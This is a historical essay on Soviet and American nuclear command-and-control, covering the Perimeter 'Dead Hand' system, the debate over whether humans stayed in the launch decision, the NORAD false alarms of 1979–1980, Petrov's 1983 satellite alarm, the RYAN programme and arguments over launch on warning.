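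Monolit, the command system of the 1960s, still depended on paper. Missile units kept sealed packets in a safe, and a coded signal told the duty officer to open one. According to Hoffman, nervous officers lost time in drills trying to cut the packets open with scissors. More seriously, headquarters could not cancel an order through Monolit.

Its successor, Signal, entered use around 1967. It automatically sent ready-made orders from headquarters to the missile units, such as orders to raise their alert level. Hoffman counts thirteen of these ready-made orders, while other accounts give thirty. Officers at the missiles still had to carry them out. An improved version, Signal-M, followed in the mid-1970s and ran from the top leadership down to the lowest missile commands. Korobushin said that a decision eventually took 13 seconds to get from Moscow to every launch site in the country. He didn't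 name the equipment, but it seems most likely to have been Signal-M or something built on it.

These systems transmitted launch orders but had no part in deciding whether to give them. They mattered more once the Soviet Union began installing missiles in silos with their warheads already attached, in the second half of the 1960s. Because warheads were no longer kept apart from the missiles, the launch order became the main barrier to firing.

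Podvig writes that the designers of the new command arrangements wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. The Fletcher committee's objection to Minuteman's calculated probabilities also applies here.

### Whether the Soviet Union planned to wait

Former officials disagree about the purpose of this speed. Korobushin said his main objective was a force that could launch as soon as it detected an attack. By his figures, satellites could report a launch about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders did not consider the attack confirmed until radar had followed the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first explosion. Ten minutes for the leaders to decide, 13 seconds for the order and 60 seconds to ready the missiles would then leave 2 minutes and 47 seconds.

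Viktor Surikov, who spent more than thirty years building and testing missile systems, told Hines and colleagues that the Soviet Union's basic position was to strike first, because the people who knew its missiles and communications best did not believe these systems could survive an attack and respond.

Podvig reaches a third conclusion, that a high-level commission in the late 1960s considered launch on warning but rejected it and recommended riding out an attack in hardened silos. The Soviet Union had no radars near American territory, so confirmation would come very late, and American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the silos. In the early 1980s the country began moving towards launching during an attack, but still after the first nuclear explosions.

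Korobushin's figure of 13 seconds is consistent with this, because an order that travels quickly is just as useful after the first explosion as before it. It may be more useful afterward, since the cables may not last. His testimony suggests that the officers who built the equipment and the leaders who would have used it may have had different plans for it.

Podvig also describes a safeguard that made waiting easier. In peacetime the launch equipment physically could not carry out a launch order until the leadership sent a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for the order. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff would arrange a conference call that probably included the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the preliminary command and wait for proof, normally nuclear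 explosions on Soviet territory. They could still decide not to retaliate, for instance if a single missile had apparently gone off by accident. Because the preliminary command did not launch any missiles, leaders could send it on fairly doubtful evidence.

The weak point was the wait. If the first explosions killed the leaders, nobody would be left to send the second order.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, used command rockets, which carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcast the order to fire as they fly over the missile fields. Engineers began work on the rockets in 1974 and started flight tests in 1979. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), the project had run into trouble when Yarynich was assigned to perfect it. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985.

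American intelligence watched a test of Perimeter on 13 November 1984 without recognising it. Two Soviet long-range missiles took off 40 minutes apart, which looked unremarkable. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed the test from interviews with Russians who designed and ran the system, and American officials corroborated key details.

The General Staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the code that unlocks the missiles and allowed the station to act without further instructions. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia. The rocket flew within radio range of missile silos in Kazakhstan and relayed the order from space, and a heavy SS-18 missile left its silo for a target area in Kamchatka. Blair says a command rocket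 would fly for about 30 minutes in a real war, so the SS-18 presumably launched some time after receiving the order, though he doesn't explain the delay.

Yarynich later described the logic to the journalist Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. As a set of rules it comes to this:

- **Activation.** Unless a senior leader has switched the system on, it does nothing.
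- **Explosions.** Once on, it monitors sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Without such signs, it goes no further.
- **Links.** If there has been an explosion, it checks its communications with the General Staff. If they still work, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without more signs of attack, it shuts down.
- **Crew.** If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
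- **Broadcast.** If the crew give the order, the command rockets take off and transmit it.

So a launch requires

$$\text{activation and explosions and dead links and the crew's order.}$$

All the conditions must be met, which the Bell engineers' fault trees showed is safer than requiring only one. But that safety depends on the conditions failing independently.

### Trying the rules on unplanned cases

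Perimeter did nothing until someone switched it on. This rule protected against accidents in peacetime, but it also meant the system might not retaliate against a surprise attack, the case planners feared most. Missiles from a submarine near the coast could reach Moscow before anyone had activated it.

When interviewers asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could trigger the system, he said it was off and would be switched on only in a crisis. Vitalii Kataev, a Central Committee official who had joined the conversation, said his department had regarded the early 1980s as a crisis, a "pre-wartime period", and had kept someone on duty every night. If leaders had applied Kataev's definition, the system could have stayed on for months or years.

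Real nuclear explosions that are not part of an enemy strike are probably a greater worry than earthquakes, because they are much harder to exclude. Surikov's design used seismic, light and radiation sensors, while Korobushin mentioned light, radioactivity and air pressure. An earthquake produces no flash or burst of radiation, so a rule that requires several signals together should exclude it. But a Soviet warhead might explode by accident, or one of the nuclear interceptors around Moscow might fire at a false track. Ron Rosenbaum asked in Slate in 2007 whether a terrorist bomb could set the system off. In each case, the sensors would correctly detect an explosion but could not determine the intention behind it.

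The check on the communication links to the General Staff is supposed to prevent a launch in such cases. After an accidental explosion, the General Staff could still report that there had been no attack. A communications failure alone would also be harmless, since the sensors would detect no explosion. The danger is that an accidental explosion and a communications failure could happen at the same time.

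Invented numbers can illustrate how likely that might be. If a month-long crisis carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, and the links are out of service for one hour in 1,000, the chance of an explosion while the links are already down is 1 in 10 million, provided the two are unrelated. But a nuclear explosion near Moscow could easily destroy the links itself. If half of such accidents did so, the chance of an explosion and dead links together would be about 1 in 20,000, or 500 times greater. Planners had made the same mistake of treating related failures as unrelated before the Black Forest incident.

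Dead links also don't prove that the leaders are dead. They might be alive, cut off from the bunker, and unwilling to retaliate for a single explosion. In the terms used for Minuteman's enabling switch, Perimeter is fail-safe while it is off and fail-enabled once it is on, because losing contact with Moscow then brings it closer to launching. (Blair's name for the activating message was "fail deadly".)

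The rule can also fail in the opposite way. If an attack killed everyone in the war room but left a line open, the system could shut down even though no one there could order retaliation.

In the dangerous cases, the last protection was the crew in the bunker. They might know little more than the sensors had reported, but they could wonder why there had been only one explosion, or whether anyone had expected an attack. They could also refuse to launch, so the protection depended heavily on whether they really had a choice.

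### Did a person remain in the sequence?

In December 1992 Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that a system was in place to launch all the remaining missiles, without anyone pushing a button, even if every command centre and every leader had been destroyed. Kataev, in a separate interview in 1993, also said that the Dead Hand had been operational by the early 1980s, and that sensors would trigger it after someone had switched it on.

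Blair's account differed slightly from theirs. He wrote in 1993 that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Blair (2014), a review, still described an apparatus that "automated retaliation". A person is present in this version, but carrying out a required procedure is different from deciding whether to launch.

Yarynich disagreed with Blair in a reply in the same newspaper, titled "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch", and later told Thompson that the bunker crew would make the decision. Hoffman, who relied heavily on Yarynich, described three duty officers in a deep, globe-shaped bunker who would have to decide whether to launch the command rockets. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, reporting on Thompson's article, also said the machine was not totally automatic.

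Some of this disagreement may come from confusing two kinds of automation. Blair wrote that command rockets could fire silo and mobile missiles without help from local crews. In a discussion below his *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Podvig accepted that individual missiles could be launched this way, but pointed out that it has almost nothing to do with an automatic decision to retaliate.

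Surikov told Hines in September 1993 that he and his subordinates had designed a system in which sensors would launch the command rockets without human involvement if the leaders were dead or out of contact. His institute's director and the party secretary for military industry both approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted. Surikov said the trigger "was never realized".

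Korobushin therefore described the trigger as operational, although Surikov, who designed it, said Korobushin had helped to stop it. Surikov seems more believable, because he had little reason to invent the rejection of his own work and he explained who approved the trigger, who stopped it and on whose advice. Korobushin may have been describing the real command rockets together with the trigger once proposed for them, or he may have wanted an American interviewer to believe that attacking the Soviet leadership was pointless. He made that point about a 1980 presidential directive that reportedly envisaged early strikes on Soviet leaders. General Andrian Danilevich, an adviser on strategy at the General Staff, also told the interviewers that his colleagues had considered an automatic trigger and found it too dangerous.

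Recollections gathered after the Soviet collapse are weak evidence, and Hines and colleagues admit that some of their interviews rest on notes or on the interviewer's own memory. A document from 1985 provides contemporary evidence. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" that leaders could activate in a crisis. Perimeter entered service that year, so the neglected proposal was very probably for a different system.

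Podvig concludes from such documents that the command system never operated in a fully automatic mode, so someone in the chain would still have had to assess the situation. He adds that outsiders do not know how much freedom the operators of the reserve command post had. There is good evidence that a person was in the sequence, but little evidence about what that person could see or had orders to do.

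### The case for a dead hand, and the secrecy problem

Perimeter's defenders argue that it made nuclear war less likely. Without it, a leader warned of an attack would have to launch within minutes or risk never retaliating. Perimeter let the leader switch it on and wait, because retaliation would follow a real attack whether or not the leader survived. If the alarm was false, nothing would explode and the system could be switched off. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that the purpose was to cool down "hotheads and extremists".

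A small calculation shows how this could work. Let $p$ be the chance that an alarm is real, $B$ the value the leader places on retaliation that waiting would forfeit, and $C$ the cost of launching on a false alarm. A leader who thinks this way launches when $pB$ is greater than $(1-p)C$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If $B$ and $C$ are equal, the leader launches once the alarm seems more likely than not to be real. Now add a backup that will retaliate anyway with probability $r$. Waiting now forfeits only $(1-r)B$, and the threshold becomes

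$$p > \frac{C}{(1-r)B+C}.$$

With $r$ at 90%, the leader should hold out until the alarm is about 91% certain.

Some evidence suggests that Soviet leaders would have welcomed an excuse to wait. During a 1972 exercise, they heard in a briefing that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) includes a general's recollection that Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, "trembled" when asked to push a button and wanted to know whether this was definitely an exercise. False warnings were also a practical problem, as a Soviet satellite alarm showed in September 1983.

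But the benefit exists only if the leader trusts the backup. Surikov's experts, who doubted that Soviet communications would survive an attack, would have put $r$ well below 90%. The formula also omits the risk of the accidents described above, which are possible for as long as the system is on. The argument is much stronger for a system with a crew than for Surikov's automatic version, which would have given the leader more time by removing the last chance to notice a mistake.

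The usual objection to Perimeter is that the Soviet Union kept it secret. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the title character complains that a doomsday machine is pointless if nobody knows about it, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) took its title from his complaint. George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the 1980s, told Thompson that he had never heard of the system. Neither had Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator when it was created.

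The objection is right about deterrence. An American planner who didn't know about Perimeter might have believed that killing the Soviet leaders would prevent retaliation, and a strike based on that belief would have met Perimeter's conditions for launching. Belyakov understood this, since he called in his 1985 memorandum for activating the automatic system "with a notification to the adversary". But the objection is weaker against the argument about false alarms, because Perimeter could calm Soviet leaders even if no American knew it existed. Yarynich regarded it as a "self-deterrent" for this reason. Thompson reports that later in life Yarynich wondered whether publicity might let it deter foreign enemies too.

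An announcement might not have worked anyway. Podvig notes that Americans were sceptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. They might have been equally sceptical of a machine whose details Moscow could not reveal without helping an attacker disable it.

### The American command rockets

The United States had command rockets before the Soviet Union. From the 1960s until 1991, its Emergency Rocket Communications System kept rockets ready to carry radio transmitters high above the earth. Officers would record an order, and a rocket would broadcast it to bombers, missile crews and other forces that had lost their normal communications. The people who received the order had to check it and act on it, whereas Perimeter's broadcast could fire the missiles directly.

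American engineers also built seismic and radiation sensors to detect nuclear explosions around the world. Thompson writes that the United States never joined these parts into a system of automatic retaliation, because it feared accidents. (A few Americans have since proposed something like it.)

The United States did have its own way to retaliate after losing its leaders. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, presidents gave certain military commanders advance authority to order a nuclear response if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter required nearly the same conditions but used sensors, rather than a general, to detect them. Blair writes that Soviet leaders rejected such delegation because their political system required control from the top. If Yarynich was right, though, the Soviets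 still ended up delegating the decision through Perimeter, to officers far more junior than the American generals.

A general can consider possibilities that a sensor's designers didn't anticipate, such as whether an explosion happened at a weapons depot. He can also make a mistake or have strong views about whether to fight. The Soviet conditions limited when a bunker crew could act, while the American arrangement relied more on the commander's judgment.

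### Perimeter in 2025 and 2026

Perimeter apparently still exists. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending lavishly to modernise it, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in a newspaper interview that it was in service. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, warned that the system might become ineffective after the American withdrawal from the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

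In the summer of 2025 the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev invoked the Dead Hand as a threat during a quarrel with President Trump, who announced on 1 August that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. Medvedev did not say whether the system was on, or even whether it worked. As of late 2026, public evidence on its condition still consists largely of statements by Russian officials and retired officers.

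Russian doctrine has changed more visibly. In the 2020 version, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it had reliable data that ballistic missiles were attacking it or its allies. The 2024 version extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Read literally, this allows launch on warning, which would reduce the need for Perimeter. Podvig suspects that the wording is partly meant to keep an attacker uncertain. Russia keeps its present procedures secret, but he infers that the basic command arrangements have probably stayed the same since Soviet times because the reasons for them haven't changed.

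## The false alarms of 1979–1983 and how people caught them

By the late 1970s the United States had warning satellites as well as radars, and NORAD's computers combined their data. In March 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, told Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that there had been seven false alarms since the first BMEWS radar station opened in 1960. NORAD's commander had assessed all seven as "no", meaning no attack. The list probably covered only serious cases. NORAD officers later told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment sent out false data perhaps two or three times a year, and nobody kept records of this before June 1980.

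In June 1978 a computer mistake at a radar station led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference, the level at which senior commanders join the call. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, noted that an attack had looked very unlikely from the start, because this radar came near the end of the warning sequence. If missiles had been coming, other sensors should already have detected them. (William Odom was Brzezinski's military assistant, and he seems to have been on the telephone for most of the alarms of these years.)

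Four more such conferences followed between October 1979 and June 1980. In two of them, the sensors had detected real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar registered a falling rocket body as a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Odom got the call at four in the morning and found it "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). He wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain. On the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time, the Soviet Union launched missiles from submarines in a training exercise. Odom (1980) explained in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The call ended five minutes later, when both missiles he mentioned had come down in Kamchatka.

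In the other two cases, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, there was nothing in the sky at all.

### November 1979: simulated missiles on live screens

On the morning of 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD showed a mass Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. Staff had been testing software on the warning system's computers, and data simulating an attack got into the live display. The system automatically sent its warnings to other command posts, so the attack appeared at SAC's headquarters and in the Pentagon.

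Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (Burr, 2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander wrote four months later that he was not sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused the failure, and he later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce it.

Harold Brown, then secretary of defense, described the response in a top-secret report to Carter, which is collected with its covering notes in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, without going through NORAD's computers, and within a minute officers there noticed a mismatch that a real attack could not have produced. The NORAD display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches, though both were working. Brown wrote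 that the conference conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes. *November 9, 1979*, a short entry on an Air Force history site, reports that this took eight minutes and that the test data ran for three.

By then ten fighters had taken off from bases in the northern United States and Canada. The aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war had also taken off, without the president aboard. Brown wrote to Carter that no nuclear forces went on alert, and he is probably right, although popular accounts often say that bomber and missile crews did. Brown had reasons to reassure Carter, but he was writing in secret, and Carter could easily have found out if the claim was false.

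The best-known story about the alarm of 9 November 1979 is probably about the alarm of 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Burr's 2012 account dates these calls to 9 November 1979, but that alarm came during the day in Washington. The June 1980 alarm is a much better match because it began at about 2:25 in the morning in Washington, with displays of 200 missiles and then 2,020.

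The November failure was avoidable. NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received one for lack of funds. After the alarm, the government paid for a new test centre. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, put the cost at $16 million.

In the meantime NORAD relied on a rule that nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Brown told Carter that this had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. Yet the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more cases within four months. On 5 March 1980 a new radar's computer matched a simulated missile to a real target. On 6 March an operator in Australia, acting on a mistaken instruction, put a switch in the wrong position and sent simulated satellite data as real. The new precautions had not kept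 test data out of the system, but test staff had told the participants about the second test 72 hours ahead and had turned on warning lights at NORAD, so everyone recognised the mistake at once.

### June 1980: the chip that wrote twos

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These filler messages had the same form as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Then a 46-cent chip in the computer that assembled the messages began to fail. According to Hart and Goldwater, it replaced zeros with twos at random places in the messages, and it affected different command posts at different times.

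Computers commonly store a decimal digit as four bits, with 0 as 0000 and 2 as 0010, so one wrong bit turns a 0 into a 2. Errors of this kind could explain the displays of 2, 200, 220, 2,000 and 2,020 missiles. They don't explain the 9,000 that appeared at one post on 28 May or the 6 that appeared at another on 6 June, because turning a 0 into a 9 (1001) or a 6 (0110) takes two wrong bits.

Borning pointed out that the messages carried none of the standard error checks. In the simplest of these, the sender adds an extra bit to each group so that the number of ones is always even. If 0000 arrives as 0010, the number of ones is odd and the receiver rejects it. The sender has to calculate the extra bit before the data reach the faulty part, because a bit calculated afterwards would match the corrupted data and the receiver would accept it.

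The fault first appeared on 28 May, when displays at SAC and at the Pentagon's alternate command post in Maryland showed false missiles for a few seconds. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD began an investigation. The main alarm came six days later. The times below, converted to Washington time, come mostly from a NORAD chronology, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980).

| Time | Event on 3 June 1980 |
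|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later 200. NORAD tells SAC that it has no sign of a launch. |
| 2:27 | SAC orders its alert crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines. |
| About 2:29 | SAC's screen has cleared. The crews shut down their engines but stay aboard. |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 ICBMs. |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles. |
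| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference. A minute later NORAD assesses the data as false. |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference. |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off in Hawaii. |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports "no". |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later. |

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that three things had persuaded them within minutes that the alarm was false: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts had different numbers. NORAD's own screens were normal throughout. But NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else, so the officers who knew most about the sensors couldn't see the error.

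The alarm then lasted another quarter of an hour, for reasons that are hard to explain. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the duty officer called the higher-level threat assessment conference "as a way of terminating the incident", so that everyone would know there was no threat. But such a conference automatically triggers other actions. Because of it, the Pacific Command's aircraft took off eleven minutes after NORAD had called the data false, and stayed up for several hours. Borning reported that about 100 B-52 crews started their engines and that missile crews went to a higher state of alert. He gave the length of the whole alert as just over three minutes, which can cover only part of it.

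On 5 June a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded to the Pentagon described a new precaution, a secure telephone link between the command posts that could override false computer data. The next afternoon NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the fault, and succeeded. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and SAC again sent crews to start their engines, although it had the telephone link and knew that the system had produced false missiles three days before. NORAD reported "no" within about four minutes. SAC took another 13 to end its alert. (GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same afternoon, states that matters stopped short of one.)

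Afterwards NORAD changed the filler messages so that they no longer looked like warnings, added error checks that followed each message throughout its preparation, and installed a display of everything it sent out. In most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with direct sensor data before sending out the crews. Technicians also checked more than 3,000 wires and found some wrongly connected. None of this required a new discovery, and any engineer who had asked what would happen if one digit of a filler message went wrong could have foreseen the alarm.

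Some doubt remained even about the chip. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

### September 1983: sunlight and Stanislav Petrov

In the American computer failures, the sensors were working, so officers could check the false data against the sensor readings. A Soviet alarm on 26 September 1983 was harder to expose because the error began with a satellite.

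The Soviet system, Oko ("eye"), used satellites in elongated orbits that viewed the American missile fields almost edge-on, so that a rocket's flame would stand out against dark space. Around the autumn equinox, sunlight reflected off high clouds reached one satellite at an angle its designers had apparently not allowed for. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, the computers at Serpukhov-15, the control centre south of the city, indicated that a missile had left a base in the United States. Within minutes they indicated four more, with the highest level of confidence.

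The duty officer was Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel and engineer who knew the system well. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later told the journalist David Hoffman and others that he had thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, which the Soviet Union had rushed into service, and the staff who watched their images had seen no rocket flames. Still, he put the odds of a real attack at about even. Soviet radars could not settle the matter until any missiles could have come over the horizon, and they detected none.

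Programmers later rewrote the software that was supposed to filter out such reflections, and the Soviet Union added satellites in a different orbit, where they would not detect the same glint at the same moment.

Petrov became famous as the man who saved the world, and the core of his story is sound. Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, made the alarm public in the 1990s and confirmed that Petrov had handled it correctly. But Petrov's job was to assess the satellite data and report to people who had other information. He could not launch missiles or order a launch, and the alarm had reportedly gone to the General Staff automatically. When Petrov received an award in New York in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that a decision to retaliate could not have rested on a single warning system.

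That statement was self-serving, but Podvig's research on the Soviet command system supports it. He found that if Soviet leaders had received such a warning, they would probably have sent the "preliminary command", which unlocked the launch channels, and then waited for nuclear explosions. If so, a wrong answer from Petrov would have brought the Soviet Union much closer to launching without causing a launch. The timing would still have made this dangerous. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and relations with Washington were worse than they had been for years. There is no public evidence that Soviet forces went on alert.

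Petrov's reasoning also assumed that a first strike would be large. An attacker who wanted to kill the Soviet leaders or disrupt their communications might have begun with only a few missiles. Petrov was right that the alarm was false, but a rule that dismissed every small attack would miss a real strike of this kind.

### RYAN: a computer model of the enemy's strength

While Oko was used to detect missiles, a Soviet intelligence programme called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", was meant to detect a decision to fire them. From 1981 the KGB asked its officers abroad to look for signs of preparation, such as lights on late in government offices, unusual activity at blood banks and the movements of senior officials.

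RYAN also had a computer model. The best public description of it is in a secret 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which the US government released in 2015. The model used about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data, chosen largely because Soviet experts thought these factors had decided the Second World War. It expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Analysts considered 60 to 70 percent reasonably safe and 40 percent dangerously low. In 1984 the figure was about 45 percent.

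A ratio of strength doesn't directly measure intentions, so the figure would have been the same whether or not anyone in Washington wanted a war. The analysts assumed that the United States would be more likely to strike as its lead grew, an understandable idea in a country that Germany had invaded by surprise in 1941. But a nuclear attacker also has to worry about the weapons that survive its first strike, which depend little on the size of its victim's economy.

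The reports from abroad had a different bias. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, recalled that his colleagues dutifully reported alarming signs they did not believe themselves. Moscow then took the reports as evidence and asked for more. Nobody seems to have recorded how often lights stayed on late in London when no attack was coming, which was the comparison needed to judge the reports.

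In November 1983 NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The National Security Archive (2013) found that it had at least four features that earlier exercises lacked. Historians disagree about how much the exercise frightened Soviet leaders. Some think the leaders saw it as a possible cover for an attack. Others, notably Simon Miles, argue that they were never seriously alarmed and that RYAN was still far from complete.

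### The argument over launching on warning

The launch-under-attack option entered the American war plan only weeks before the simulated attack appeared on NORAD's screens. Air Force planners had wanted such an option for years. A 1968 SAC history collected by the National Security Archive (2019) described firing on warning as "the best military answer" to Soviet submarines, whose missiles might keep Minuteman from launching. Blair recalled practising such launches a hundred times as a young officer in the early 1970s.

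Odom wanted to cancel the option. In a memorandum that autumn, he argued that the warning systems were not good enough to establish that American missiles were under attack. He also asked what a quick launch would achieve, since many of its targets would be "empty Soviet silos". The explosions could also destroy American warheads that arrived later, an effect planners called fratricide. Odom's superiors disregarded his advice. Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran official, thought that launching on warning during an intense crisis would be "inexcusably dangerous".

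President Reagan's policy was deliberately ambiguous. Under a 1981 directive, the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but would leave Soviet planners very uncertain about what it would do. This could deter an attack without committing a president to anything. Its weakness was that the uncertainty depended on forces and crews that really could launch quickly, and they would also be ready to launch during a false alarm.

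Borning saw a problem with one compromise, switching to launch on warning only in a crisis. Leaving it off in peacetime would amount to admitting that the warning system was not fully reliable, yet the policy would rely on that system in a crisis, when a mistake was most dangerous.

Both sides can draw on the June 1980 chronology. NORAD's formal "no" came 29 minutes after the first false missile appeared, long after a real one from a nearby submarine would have landed. Critics could reply that SAC got an informal answer by telephone almost immediately, and that waiting did no harm because the attack wasn't real. Hart and Goldwater worried that an enemy might feed stray data into the system just before a genuine attack, and that officers who had learned to disbelieve their screens might still be looking for the fault when the warheads arrived.

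The dispute reached the courts in the mid-1980s, when Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense. Johnson argued that a launch on warning would leave so little time that computers and the officers running them would in effect decide whether to launch. He claimed the government had therefore unlawfully given away powers that the Constitution reserves to Congress, which declares war, and to the president. A federal court dismissed the case as a political question, one that judges must leave to the elected branches, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1988.

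So no court examined whether Johnson was right about the facts. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 are some evidence against him, because officers checked the computers' output and rejected it. But those officers did not have to make a launch decision within a few minutes. A computer's warning can be close to a launch decision if the person who receives it has time only to agree.

### Accidents built in, or checks that worked

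The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation for failures like these in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators can't quickly understand, while tight coupling means that one event leads to the next so fast that people have little chance to step in. Perrow thought that extra safety devices often make matters worse because they add complexity.

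In the June alarm, the false warning came through filler messages that NORAD sent to make sure a real warning would get through. The threat assessment conference, which was meant to settle doubts, led to an aircraft taking off.

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids, and found organisations that ran dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. They attributed this to constant training, backup equipment and staff, leaders who put safety first, and a habit of learning from mistakes. American officials made a similar case about the warning system. Brown assured Carter that because people interpreted the data, there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken." Hart and Goldwater agreed that the country had in no way come close to nuclear war. Borning, who was much more critical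 of the computers, also thought the country had been nowhere near a launch.

Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and sided mostly with Perrow. He argued that the alarms could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. He also thought that officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the system badly. GAO was blunter than most officials, telling a congressional committee in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

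NORAD learned some things between November and June. For example, it launched no fighters the second time. But it got its separate test computer only after the accident that the computer would have prevented, and SAC's crews started their engines on 6 June because of a known fault. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, had written after the November alarm that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

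Sagan's point about crises seems the hardest to answer. The main safeguard in 1979 and 1980 was that officers could compare NORAD's display with the sensors. They could do this just as well in a crisis, but they might be less willing to believe the sensors. Borning cited a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when American commanders in Europe received four reports at once that together looked like the start of a war. Each had an innocent explanation. The unidentified jets over Turkey were swans, the hundred Soviet fighters over Syria were escorting Syria's president, the British bomber reported shot down had a mechanical fault, and the Soviet fleet on the move was on a planned exercise.

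Soviet officers could also have seen the American reaction. After the June 1980 alarm, reporters asked a Pentagon spokesman whether Soviet forces might respond to an American alert with one of their own, causing the Americans to go further. He said he would duck the question. The Pentagon detected no Soviet response that June, but Leonid Brezhnev had already complained to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger."

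The fact that none of the alarms led to war is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose there were twenty serious alarms during the Cold War, each with the same chance $p$ of starting a nuclear war. The chance of surviving them all is

$$(1-p)^{20}.$$

If $p$ is 10%, the chance of a peaceful record is about 12%, so the record makes such a high risk look unlikely. The chance rises to 82% if $p$ is 1%, and to 99.8% if $p$ is 0.01%. We can hardly tell from the record which of these last two values is right, although one is a hundred times as dangerous as the other.

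There is a further difficulty. If one of the alarms had led to a full nuclear war, probably nobody would be compiling lists of false alarms, so any list that exists was likely to contain only survivors, however large the risk had been. (A war might have left some historians alive, so the argument weakens the evidence without destroying it.)

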